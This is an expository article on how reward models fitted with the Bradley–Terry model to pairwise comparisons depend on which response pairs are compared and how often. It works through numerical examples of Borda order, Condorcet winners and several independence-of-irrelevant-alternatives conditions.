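# How the choice of compared pairs changes learned rewards, and independence of irrelevant alternatives

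## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a function, learned from comparisons, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train AI systems, especially large language models, to produce outputs that people prefer. They usually show people two responses at a time, ask which is better, and fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. This formula is an assumption about people, and real preferences may not fit it. When they don't, the learned scores depend on which responses were candidates, which pairs people compared, and how often they compared them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this dependence. Economists and voting theorists know related problems as "independence of irrelevant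 alternatives", roughly the idea that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

### From a comparison to a trained language model

A prompt is the text a language model receives, either a single question or a conversation so far, and a response is the text it produces. An annotator, which can be a person or a language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on the verdicts of other language models.

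InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, is a typical case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and built a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had annotators rank four to nine responses at once, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Their reward model was a language model with its last layer changed so that it returned one number for a prompt and response.

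Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds between two responses by e⁵, or about 148. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the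 policy.

### The formula and the loss

Write r(i) for the score of response i. The win probability of i over j is the share of the annotator population that prefers i to j. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that, for every pair of responses to a prompt,

P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), so about 73% of annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Each extra point of score multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72.

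To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss. Each comparison contributes

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

A comparison adds 0.31 to the total loss if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer i to j and no other data bear on the pair, raising i's reward relative to j's lowers the loss on 73 comparisons and raises it on the other 27. The total is smallest when i's reward exceeds j's by log(73/27), almost exactly 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

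The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no win probability, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so the zero point can also vary between prompts. Developers therefore set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their reward so that responses written by their annotators scored 0 on average. Checking whether two reward models agree requires comparing the gaps between their scores for responses to the same prompt, because the raw scores can differ just because the zero points do.

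### From chess to language models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice. The Elo ratings used in modern chess are closely related, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used them as an analogy when it applied the model to training AI agents. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and the difference in predicted reward between the clips corresponded to a difference in Elo points.

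In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines the score of a response as β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels between two responses. Training the policy on the logistic loss then fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons, so results about the fitted reward also apply to the reward implicit in the policy. They apply less reliably to the policy's behavior. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that if the reference policy strongly favors the response people disprefer, DPO can lower its loss and still leave that response more probable.

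### Candidates, pairs and frequencies

The formula does not specify which comparisons to collect. The candidate set is the set of responses that can appear in a comparison. The comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between two responses if annotators compared them. The pair frequency of an edge is the share of all comparisons that were between its two responses.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 comparisons among four responses to one prompt: 500 of A against B, 300 of B against C and 200 of C against D. The comparison graph is a chain, with pair frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along it and zero for the other three possible pairs. Although nobody compared A with D, the fit gives the gap between their scores as the sum of the three gaps along the chain. Without the comparisons of B against C, the graph would split into two pieces, and no judgment would link the scores of A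 and B to those of C and D. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call a connected graph a necessary condition for a global ranking. Even then, a neural reward model will score all four responses, because it computes scores from the text using patterns learned elsewhere. The gap between A and D is then an extrapolation, with no chain of human judgments about this prompt to support it.

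Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast reward modelling with elections, where every voter can usually rank the same short list. In reward modelling, there are infinitely many possible responses, each annotator sees only a few of them, and only a few annotators see each response, so someone has to choose which responses to compare. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their responses from models trained on human-written demonstrations, and some from policies already trained against a reward. Another common source, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), is best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws several responses and uses the best of them to build a pair.

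Discarding comparisons after collection also changes pair frequencies, often without anyone treating this as a decision about the reward. In the 2017 experiments, pairs that the human called incomparable were left out of the database. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use remembered facts about a user, discarded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and similar faults. Giving a pair more weight in the loss has the same effect as including it more often. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss for each prompt by its number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine ranked responses doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

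### When annotators differ

Some of the disagreement among annotators is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model handles this kind of inconsistency well because it describes a person who has a fixed score for each option but sometimes errs.

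Lasting differences between people are harder to accommodate. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the disagreement could be noise, real differences of opinion, or both. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which harms the minority who need it.

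A group's combined choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each member's choices fit it. Suppose half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The win probabilities are then as follows.

| Pair | First half | Second half | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| B over C | 88% | 50% | 69% |
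| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% |

In the whole population, the odds of A over B are 2.23 to 1, and so are the odds of B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the model predicts that A beats C at 4.97 to 1, a win probability of 83%. The actual probability is 74%. They differ because pooling people averages their probabilities, while the model adds score differences, and the logistic function that converts score differences into probabilities is nonlinear.

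A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of the annotators score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, another third give those scores to B, C and A in that order, and the last third give them to C, A and B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 59% of comparisons. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the standard example. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

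The Bradley–Terry model is misspecified for both populations, meaning that no set of scores reproduces the true win probabilities. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fits a connected graph of comparisons exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. For the half-indifferent population, the sum around this loop is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05, or 0.55. This condition is hard to meet because ten responses have 45 win probabilities, and the model has only nine free score gaps to match them.

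It can also miss errors. A chain of comparisons contains no loop, so scores can match any set of answers along it perfectly. A team that compared only A with B and B with C would get a perfect fit and would predict 83% for A and C, the pair it never compared. Even an exact fit doesn't show that the reward measures what the developer wanted. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual liking for concise answers or familiar formats can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

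If no scores fit the comparisons, the fitting procedure still returns some, and the Borda score helps to describe them. A response's Borda score is its average win probability against opponents drawn from a stated distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues weight all the alternatives equally, whereas Halpern and colleagues draw opponents from the distribution that generated the candidates. Both prove that, under their respective conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. These scores depend on the choice of opponents. In the circular population, A has a Borda score of 50% against an even mix of B and C, but 55% if three quarters of its opponents are B, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

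When the win probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, this sensitivity has no lasting effect on the reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce the win probability of every pair that annotators compared, provided the reward model is flexible enough to represent them. If the graph of compared pairs is connected, those probabilities also determine the score gaps between all other pairs. Two teams could therefore choose different pairs and, with enough answers, learn the same reward. If the population does not fit the model, the teams are not guaranteed to learn the same reward, even if they ask the same people.

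## Working out what the fitted reward estimates

A team that knows the win probabilities and its own pair frequencies can calculate the reward it would learn if the number of comparisons grew without bound while each pair kept the same share of them. Sampling error then disappears, so any difference between two teams' rewards comes from their choice of comparisons. The calculation is simplest if every response has its own freely adjustable score.

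Suppose 100 annotators, who never make mistakes, rank three responses from best to worst. 45 rank them A, B, C; 10 rank them A, C, B; 5 rank them B, A, C; and 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority therefore prefers A to B (55 to 45), A to C (60 to 40), and B to C (90 to 10), and 55 annotators rank A first.

These win probabilities do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. The odds of A over B are 1.22 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 9 to 1. Under the model, the odds of A over C would be the product of these, 11 to 1, so A would beat C in 92% of comparisons, but the true figure is 60%. Any set of scores must therefore get at least one pair wrong, and how often each pair is compared determines how the errors are spread across the pairs.

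### What the loss minimizes

Write p(i, j) for the true win probability of i over j, q(i, j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)) for the fitted one, and w(i, j) for the pair frequency. With unlimited data, the average logistic loss is the sum over pairs of

w(i, j) × [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Pukdee and colleagues split the bracket into two parts. One is the entropy of the annotators' answers, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is large when annotators are evenly divided and which no choice of scores can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities,

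D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Minimizing the loss is therefore the same as minimizing the sum of w(i, j) × D(p, q), the divergence averaged over pairs by their frequency. A pair that nobody compared has zero weight, so the fit can be wrong about it at no cost.

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best scores are about 1.25 for B and 0.96 for A, with C fixed at 0. Their average divergence is 0.039. Scores of 2.40 for A and 2.20 for B would match A–B and B–C perfectly, but they would fit A–C so poorly that the average would rise to 0.124. The best fit ranks B above A even though a majority prefers A to B. Scores that tie A with B fit almost as well, with an average divergence of 0.044 at best.

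The total loss in this example is 0.60, and entropy accounts for 0.56 of it. A team that looks only at the loss cannot tell how much comes from disagreement among annotators and how much from a model that doesn't fit them.

Pukdee and colleagues' theorem holds for any family of reward models, including neural networks too small to represent every set of scores, and its average is over prompts as well as pairs. Their "true" win probability is the win probability in the dataset. If one group of annotators compared A with B and another compared B with C, then p(A, B) describes the first group and p(B, C) the second, and the fit combines the two probabilities as if they came from one population.

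### The balance condition

At the minimum, a small change to any score leaves the loss unchanged. Raising r(i) slightly changes the loss on the pair i and j at the rate w(i, j) × [q(i, j) − p(i, j)]. Adding up these rates over all opponents j and setting the total to zero gives, for every response i,

Σⱼ w(i, j) × [p(i, j) − q(i, j)] = 0.

For each response, then, the errors in the fitted win probabilities sum to zero when weighted by how often each pair is compared, so if the fit overstates the response's chances against some opponents, it must understate them against others.

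With equal frequencies, the fitted probability that A beats B is 43%, 12 points too low, and the fitted probability that A beats C is 72%, 12 points too high. B's fitted probability of winning is 12 points too high against A and 12 points too low against C. The errors are the same size because each response has only two opponents, and its two errors, weighted by how often each pair is compared, must cancel. For the same reason, if annotators compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the error on that pair would be a third as large as the other two.

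The condition is much older than reward modelling. It appears in a theorem that Lester Ford published in 1957, which Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) restate in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. In Ford's version, each competitor's actual number of wins equals the number that the fitted scores predict. Ford also showed that exactly one set of scores, up to the zero point, satisfies this if, however the competitors are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Otherwise the loss keeps falling as the gap between the groups grows, and no finite scores minimize it. In CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people per prompt ranked four responses, Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of rankings met Ford's requirement.

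Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive the same balance condition for DPO.

A neural reward model cannot adjust each score separately, because a change that raises one response's score also moves the scores of similar responses. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, such as length and politeness. The errors then balance for each feature instead of each response, so results about the order of individual responses may fail. Holliday and colleagues deliberately leave these links out of their theory, then test its predictions by training Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral NeMo, three families of open-weight language models, with DPO on CoVal rankings. The trained models' probabilities agreed closely with the theory. This is good evidence for a few responses to one prompt, but weaker evidence for a reward model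 that must score thousands of prompts at once.

### When the frequencies have no effect

Pair frequencies do not affect the limit when the win probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model and the comparison graph is connected. A single set of scores then makes the divergence zero on every pair, whatever the weights, so there is no trade-off between fitting one pair and fitting another. The frequencies affect only how quickly sampling error shrinks. Suppose A beat C in 92% of comparisons instead of 60%, with the other two win probabilities unchanged. The learned scores for A, B and C would be 2.40, 2.20 and 0 under any pair frequencies, even if annotators never compared one of the three pairs.

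### When the fit follows the Borda order

Suppose a team draws both responses in each comparison independently from one distribution, such as the outputs of a single policy, and write d(i) for the probability of drawing i. The pair frequency of i and j is then proportional to d(i) × d(j). Putting this into the balance condition and dividing by d(i) gives

Σⱼ d(j) × σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σⱼ d(j) × p(i, j).

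The right-hand side is the Borda score of i against opponents drawn from d, counting half a win when i is drawn against itself. The left-hand side increases with the fitted score r(i), and it is the same function of r(i) for every response because all responses face the same mix of opponents. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

Equal pair frequencies are the special case in which every d(i) is the same. In the population of 100, the average win probability against the other two responses is 67.5% for B, 57.5% for A and 25% for C, the same order as in the fit. A majority prefers A to B, but the fit ranks B higher because B does much better than A against C.

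Holliday and colleagues credit the result to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009), which proved it for voters with complete rankings. Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, and Zermelo's chess method puts the candidates in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version for reward models adds a small penalty on large scores, so that a minimum exists even if one response wins every comparison. With equal frequencies, the penalty does not change the order, because it only adds another term that rises with r(i). Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to responses drawn independently from any single distribution.

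The choice of opponent distribution can reverse the order of two responses' Borda scores. In the population of 100, A's Borda score exceeds B's when C makes up less than one seventh of the draws, however the rest divide between A and B. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups of users and three responses, raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. They also estimated a reward for each political group from 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Shifting a fifth of the probability in the opponent distribution changed which answer had the highest Borda score. Because the rewards and sampling distributions are modelled, this calculation shows that real disagreement can produce a reversal, but not how often reward datasets contain one.

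Teams can check whether their comparison frequencies have the form that the result requires. For any four responses, the frequency of A–B times that of C–D must equal the frequency of A–C times that of B–D, and also the frequency of A–D times that of B–C. With only three responses, and comparisons on every pair, some distribution d always reproduces the frequencies. If a team compares an old policy's outputs with one another, does the same for a new policy, and pools the data, the combined dataset generally won't have the required form, even if each batch does.

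The Borda order also doesn't determine the gaps between scores, and a trained policy depends on those gaps. Holliday and colleagues found a CoVal prompt for which adding one annotator who ranked a response first cut that response's predicted probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27. Under Borda voting, adding a ranking that puts a response first never lowers that response's position. Under DPO it can lower the response's probability, because the extra ranking changes all the gaps together and the policy magnifies them. In this example, β was 0.1 and the reference policy put nearly all its probability on another response. With a uniform reference policy, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible effects of this kind in CoVal.

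The option with the highest Borda score also may not have the highest average reward. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them, so the fitted reward ranks it first when all pairs are compared equally often. More comparisons would not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone, because different strengths of preference can produce identical win probabilities.

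### When the comparison graph is a tree

Outside these cases, different responses face different mixes of opponents, so ranking them by win rate can give a different order from the fitted rewards. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, equally often, B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%. The fit still ranks A first because all of A's comparisons were against B, and A won most of them.

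This graph is a tree, a connected graph without loops. Every tree with at least two responses has a response with only one opponent. The balance condition for that response contains a single error, so the error must be zero. Removing the response leaves a smaller tree, and the same argument then applies until no edges remain. The fitted reward therefore gives each compared pair its true win probability, and the reward gap between any other two responses is the sum of the log odds along the path between them.

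When the compared pairs form a tree, the choice of pairs affects the learned scores in the limit, but how often each pair is compared does not. A team that made 99% of its comparisons on one pair would eventually learn the same scores as a team that divided them equally across the same tree. Three responses allow three trees, and the scores learned from each have a different error on the pair that tree leaves out.

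- Comparing only A–B and B–C puts A above B by 0.20 and B above C by 2.20. The fit predicts that A beats C in 92% of comparisons, not 60%.
- Comparing only A–C and B–C puts A above C by 0.41 and B above C by 2.20, so B is above A by 1.79. The fit predicts that B beats A in 86% of comparisons, when B actually wins 45%.
- Comparing only A–B and A–C puts A above B by 0.20 and above C by 0.41. The fit predicts that B beats C in 55% of comparisons, not 90%.

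A similar argument covers larger graphs. Suppose removing one edge would split the graph in two. If we add up the balance conditions for all the responses on one side, the errors on pairs within that side cancel, leaving only the error on the connecting edge, which must therefore be zero. So errors can occur only on pairs that belong to a loop.

### How often A must meet B to overtake it

The tree without A–B puts B first, and equal frequencies also put B first, but a team that spends enough of its comparisons on A–B will put A first. To find the threshold, let the frequencies of A–C and B–C be equal, and let A–B be t times as frequent as each of them. Dividing through by the common frequency, the balance conditions for A and B are

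t × [0.55 − q(A, B)] + 0.60 − q(A, C) = 0

t × [0.45 − q(B, A)] + 0.90 − q(B, C) = 0.

If A and B tie, q(A, B) and q(B, A) are both 0.5, and q(A, C) equals q(B, C). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.1t − 0.3 = 0, so t = 3. Adding the two equations gives both A and B a fitted probability of 75% of beating C, so their fitted rewards are log 3, or 1.10, higher than C's.

It remains to show that A leads whenever t is above 3. In general, subtracting the equations gives

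2t × [0.55 − q(A, B)] − 0.30 = q(A, C) − q(B, C).

If A scores above B, the right-hand side is positive and q(A, B) is greater than 0.5. The left-hand side is then less than 0.1t − 0.3, so 0.1t − 0.3 must be positive and t must exceed 3. If B scores above A, the inequalities reverse and t must be below 3. A therefore scores above B exactly when annotators compare A with B more than three times as often as they compare each of them with C.

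The table gives the scores under several plans, with C fixed at 0.

| A–B | A–C | B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.41 | 2.20 | B, A, C |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.96 | 1.25 | B, A, C |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.10 | A and B tie |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.16 | 1.04 | A, B, C |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.40 | 2.20 | A, B, C |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.41 | 0.20 | A, B, C |

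The same derivation works for any three responses in which A beats B but B does better against C. The threshold is

t = [p(B, C) − p(A, C)] / [2p(A, B) − 1],

or B's advantage against the third response divided by A's margin of victory over B. Narrow majorities need many more direct comparisons to prevail. If A beat B by only 51 to 49, with the other win probabilities unchanged, the threshold would be 15.

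The team records every judgment accurately under each of these plans, and collecting more judgments under the same plan would not change the resulting order. Someone who has only the final scores cannot tell whether B scores higher than A because more people prefer B to A or because the team compared both with C so often.

### When chosen and rejected responses are independent

Whether the frequencies matter depends on whether the Bradley–Terry model holds, and Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on the dataset that guarantees it. For a given prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response must be statistically independent. Write p₊(y) for the probability that response y appears as the chosen one and p₋(y) for the probability that it appears as the rejected one. Under independence, the probability of a record in which y beats z is p₊(y) × p₋(z), and the probability of a record in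 which z beats y is p₊(z) × p₋(y). The odds of y over z are then

[p₊(y) / p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(z) / p₋(z)].

This is a quantity for y divided by the same quantity for z, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, so the score of a response y is log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

Drawing two candidates independently and then asking an annotator to choose between them does not meet the condition, because the annotator's choice can make the winner and loser dependent. If a team drew pairs this way for the population of 100, the chosen and rejected responses would be dependent. If they were independent, the win probabilities would fit the model, and they do not.

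Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can satisfy the condition by design, using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. Suppose a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model independently writes every rejected one. If the strong model produces a response 2% of the time and the weak model produces it 0.5% of the time, its score is log 4, or 1.39. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but the score measures how much more likely the strong model is to write the response than the weak one. If nobody judged the pairs, the score provides no separate evidence that people prefer the response. Replacing the weak model changes the win probabilities and therefore the reward, so the reward can depend on how the team built its dataset even when the fit is perfect.

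Pukdee and colleagues prove only a weak form of the converse. If the win probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, then some dataset with independent chosen and rejected responses has the same win probabilities, but the team's own dataset may not have this independence. For example, suppose annotators are evenly split on every pair and the team compares only A with B and B with C. Equal scores fit the win probabilities perfectly. But A is sometimes chosen and C is sometimes rejected, so if chosen and rejected responses were independent, A would sometimes be chosen over C, and the team never compares those two. Dependence between chosen and rejected responses therefore doesn't prove that the model is misspecified.

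### When each pair has a single annotator

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with the Borda result. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the population of 100, A is the Condorcet winner, but the fit with equal frequencies puts B above it. The paper addresses why reward models work well in practice if they can fail in this way. It notes that developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison, and proves that if each pair of responses to a prompt is judged by exactly one annotator, the reward model puts the Condorcet winner first when there is one. The model also reproduces the complete majority ranking when the majorities form one.

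The two results are compatible because they use different win probabilities. With one answer per pair, each recorded win probability is either 0 or 1, and the "majority" is a single person. All pairs are equally frequent, so the fit still follows the Borda order, but a response's Borda score is now its share of recorded wins. A response that won all its comparisons must therefore come first. Its fitted reward would grow without limit, but a small penalty of the kind that Siththaranjan and colleagues use keeps it finite. The theorem guarantees only that the reward respects the recorded answers, which may not agree with the population.

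In the example they often don't. Suppose a different annotator, chosen at random, judges each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.45 × 0.90, or 40.5%. C wins both 4% of the time, and the answers form a cycle in the remaining 22.5% of cases. The reward model is more likely to put B first than A, and it satisfies the theorem when it puts B first. If one annotator judged all three pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did when they ranked a whole set of responses, A would come first 55% of the time.

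Even that majority for A can disappear when a reward model learns from many prompts. This can happen with a large number of nearly identical prompts, each with its own versions of A, B and C and its own single annotator. The recorded answers on any one prompt are all zeros and ones, but a neural reward model gives nearly identical texts nearly identical scores, so it has to fit the pooled answers, which split 55 to 45, 60 to 40 and 90 to 10. The unlimited-data analysis then applies again, and B comes first. How far real datasets resemble this case depends on how much the reward model generalizes between prompts. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues does not cover this generalization because it treats each prompt separately.

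Their assumption also excludes datasets in which some pairs are compared more often than others. Xiao and colleagues note that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that the fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking when the number of comparisons differs between pairs. For datasets with several annotators per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the individual answers with one majority verdict per pair before fitting. This changes the estimator. In the population of 100, with one verdict for every pair, it would rank A first because A wins two majority verdicts and B wins one.

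## Deciding which kind of independence to require

Most of the 100 annotators prefer A to B, but when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks B above A because B does better against C. A critic could object that this violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Four conditions go by that name or a similar one, and the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies some but not others. A team may also want a fifth property, that the result should not depend on how often it compares each pair.

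| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same | Does the fit meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's | How annotators rank other responses | The order of A and B | No |
| Luce's | Which other options are on offer | The odds of choosing A over B | Its predictions do, but people's choices may not |
| Candidate-removal independence | A third response leaves the candidate set | The order of A and B | No |
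| Independence of irrelevant matches | Comparisons that involve neither A nor B | The order of A and B | Only under some pair frequencies |
| Independence of pair frequencies | How often annotators compare each pair | The order of A and B | Only in special cases |

### Changing opinions of C, and removing C

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any collection of individual rankings into one collective ranking. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, states Arrow's independence condition for two collections of rankings by the same people. If each person's order of A and B is the same in both collections, the collective order of A and B must be too.

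Suppose the 40 annotators who rank the responses B, C, A change their minds about C and now rank them B, A, C. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, and 55 of the 100 annotators still prefer A. But A now beats C in every comparison instead of 60% of them. Under equal pair frequencies, A's average win probability rises from 57.5% to 77.5%, while B's stays at 67.5%. With C's score fixed at 0, A's fitted score rises from 0.96 to about 3.1, and B's from 1.25 to about 2.8. A now scores higher than B, so the fit fails Arrow's condition.

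Candidate-removal independence keeps the annotators' opinions fixed and changes the candidate set. If the team deletes C from the original example, only the comparisons of A with B remain, and the fit puts A above B by log(55/45), or 0.20. The fit puts B above A when C is present, so it fails this condition too. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which adding a third option also moved a trained policy away from the majority's choice.

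The same example breaks both conditions, which makes them easy to confuse, but a method can meet one without the other. Suppose a team scores every response by its win probability against a fixed panel of reference responses that are not candidates. Removing a candidate then does not change the other scores. But the order of A and B still depends on how annotators rank each against the panel, so the method fails Arrow's condition. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997), a survey of more than forty results, lists Arrow's condition separately from one named after John Nash, which concerns choosing from a reduced set of options.

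### What the model assumes about choice

Luce's condition is about how people choose, and the other conditions are about how a method turns their answers into an order. Write P(A | S) for the probability that a randomly drawn person picks A from a set of options S. Luce's condition requires that, for any two sets S and T that both contain A and B,

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T).

The Bradley–Terry model has this property built in. Its usual extension to larger sets gives each option a weight of exp(r), and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options. The ratio of A's probability to B's is then exp(r(A) − r(B)), whatever the other options are.

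Luce's condition also restricts pairwise data. Let a, b and c be the shares of people who would choose A, B and C from all three. The condition requires the odds of A over B, B over C and A over C in separate pairs to be a/b, b/c and a/c. The first two odds then multiply to give the third, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The 100 annotators' odds do not multiply this way, so their choices cannot satisfy Luce's condition.

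A mixed population can violate the condition even if each of its members satisfies it. In the population where half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C and the other half choose at random, annotators offered only A and B choose A at odds of 2.23 to 1. When C is added, the odds of A over B rise to 2.66 to 1. The annotators who favor A hardly ever pick C, but a third of the random choosers do, so those who favor A make a larger share of the remaining choices between A and B. Uneven attention has a similar effect. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that it generically breaks the rule that log odds sum to zero around a loop.

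Fitting the model to such a population makes Arrow's condition fail. If Luce's condition held, comparisons with C would be good evidence about A and B. In the population of 100, A beats C at 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 9 to 1, which would imply that B beats A at 6 to 1. In the direct comparison, A beats B at 1.22 to 1. The model assumes Luce's condition, under which the direct and indirect evidence could differ only through sampling error, so fitting it produces a compromise in which A beats B 43% of the time. Opinions about C therefore affect the fitted order of A and B through the indirect evidence. When the 40 annotators move C below A, the indirect evidence favors A over B, and the fitted order reverses.

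### Near-duplicates and larger menus

Luce's condition is least plausible when two of the options are nearly the same. In the standard example, a traveler is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. Then a blue bus starts running that is identical except for its color. Luce's condition keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each option must get a third of the trips. But the car would presumably keep half of the trips, and the buses would split the rest. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's theory in 1960.

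Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that this problem is unavoidable with text, since almost any response has others that are virtually equivalent. Their version of the example uses "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at a person's favorite pet. They also show that a reward model that assumes Luce's condition can learn the wrong preference. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another, and each person chooses at random among responses of the kind they like. Annotators choose from three responses, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its votes, so each of its responses gets 30% and the minority's gets 40%. A reward model fit to these choices scores the minority's response log(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each of the others.

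Pairwise comparisons avoid the error in this example. Each of the majority's two responses beats the minority's response 60% of the time, and the majority's responses are even with each other. Scores that put both majority responses log(1.5), or 0.41, above the third reproduce all three win probabilities exactly. So this population's pairwise choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, even though its choices from larger menus violate Luce's condition. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the flaw as not pronounced in the common approach of fitting pairwise data. But their two-type population is a favorable case. In the population of 100, the violation of Luce's condition shows up even in pairwise data.

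For queries with n responses, drawn independently from one policy, Xu and colleagues prove when the majority loses. Let s be the probability that the policy writes a response of the majority's kind. That kind ends up with the lower reward if the share of people who like it is below

(s − sⁿ) / (1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ).

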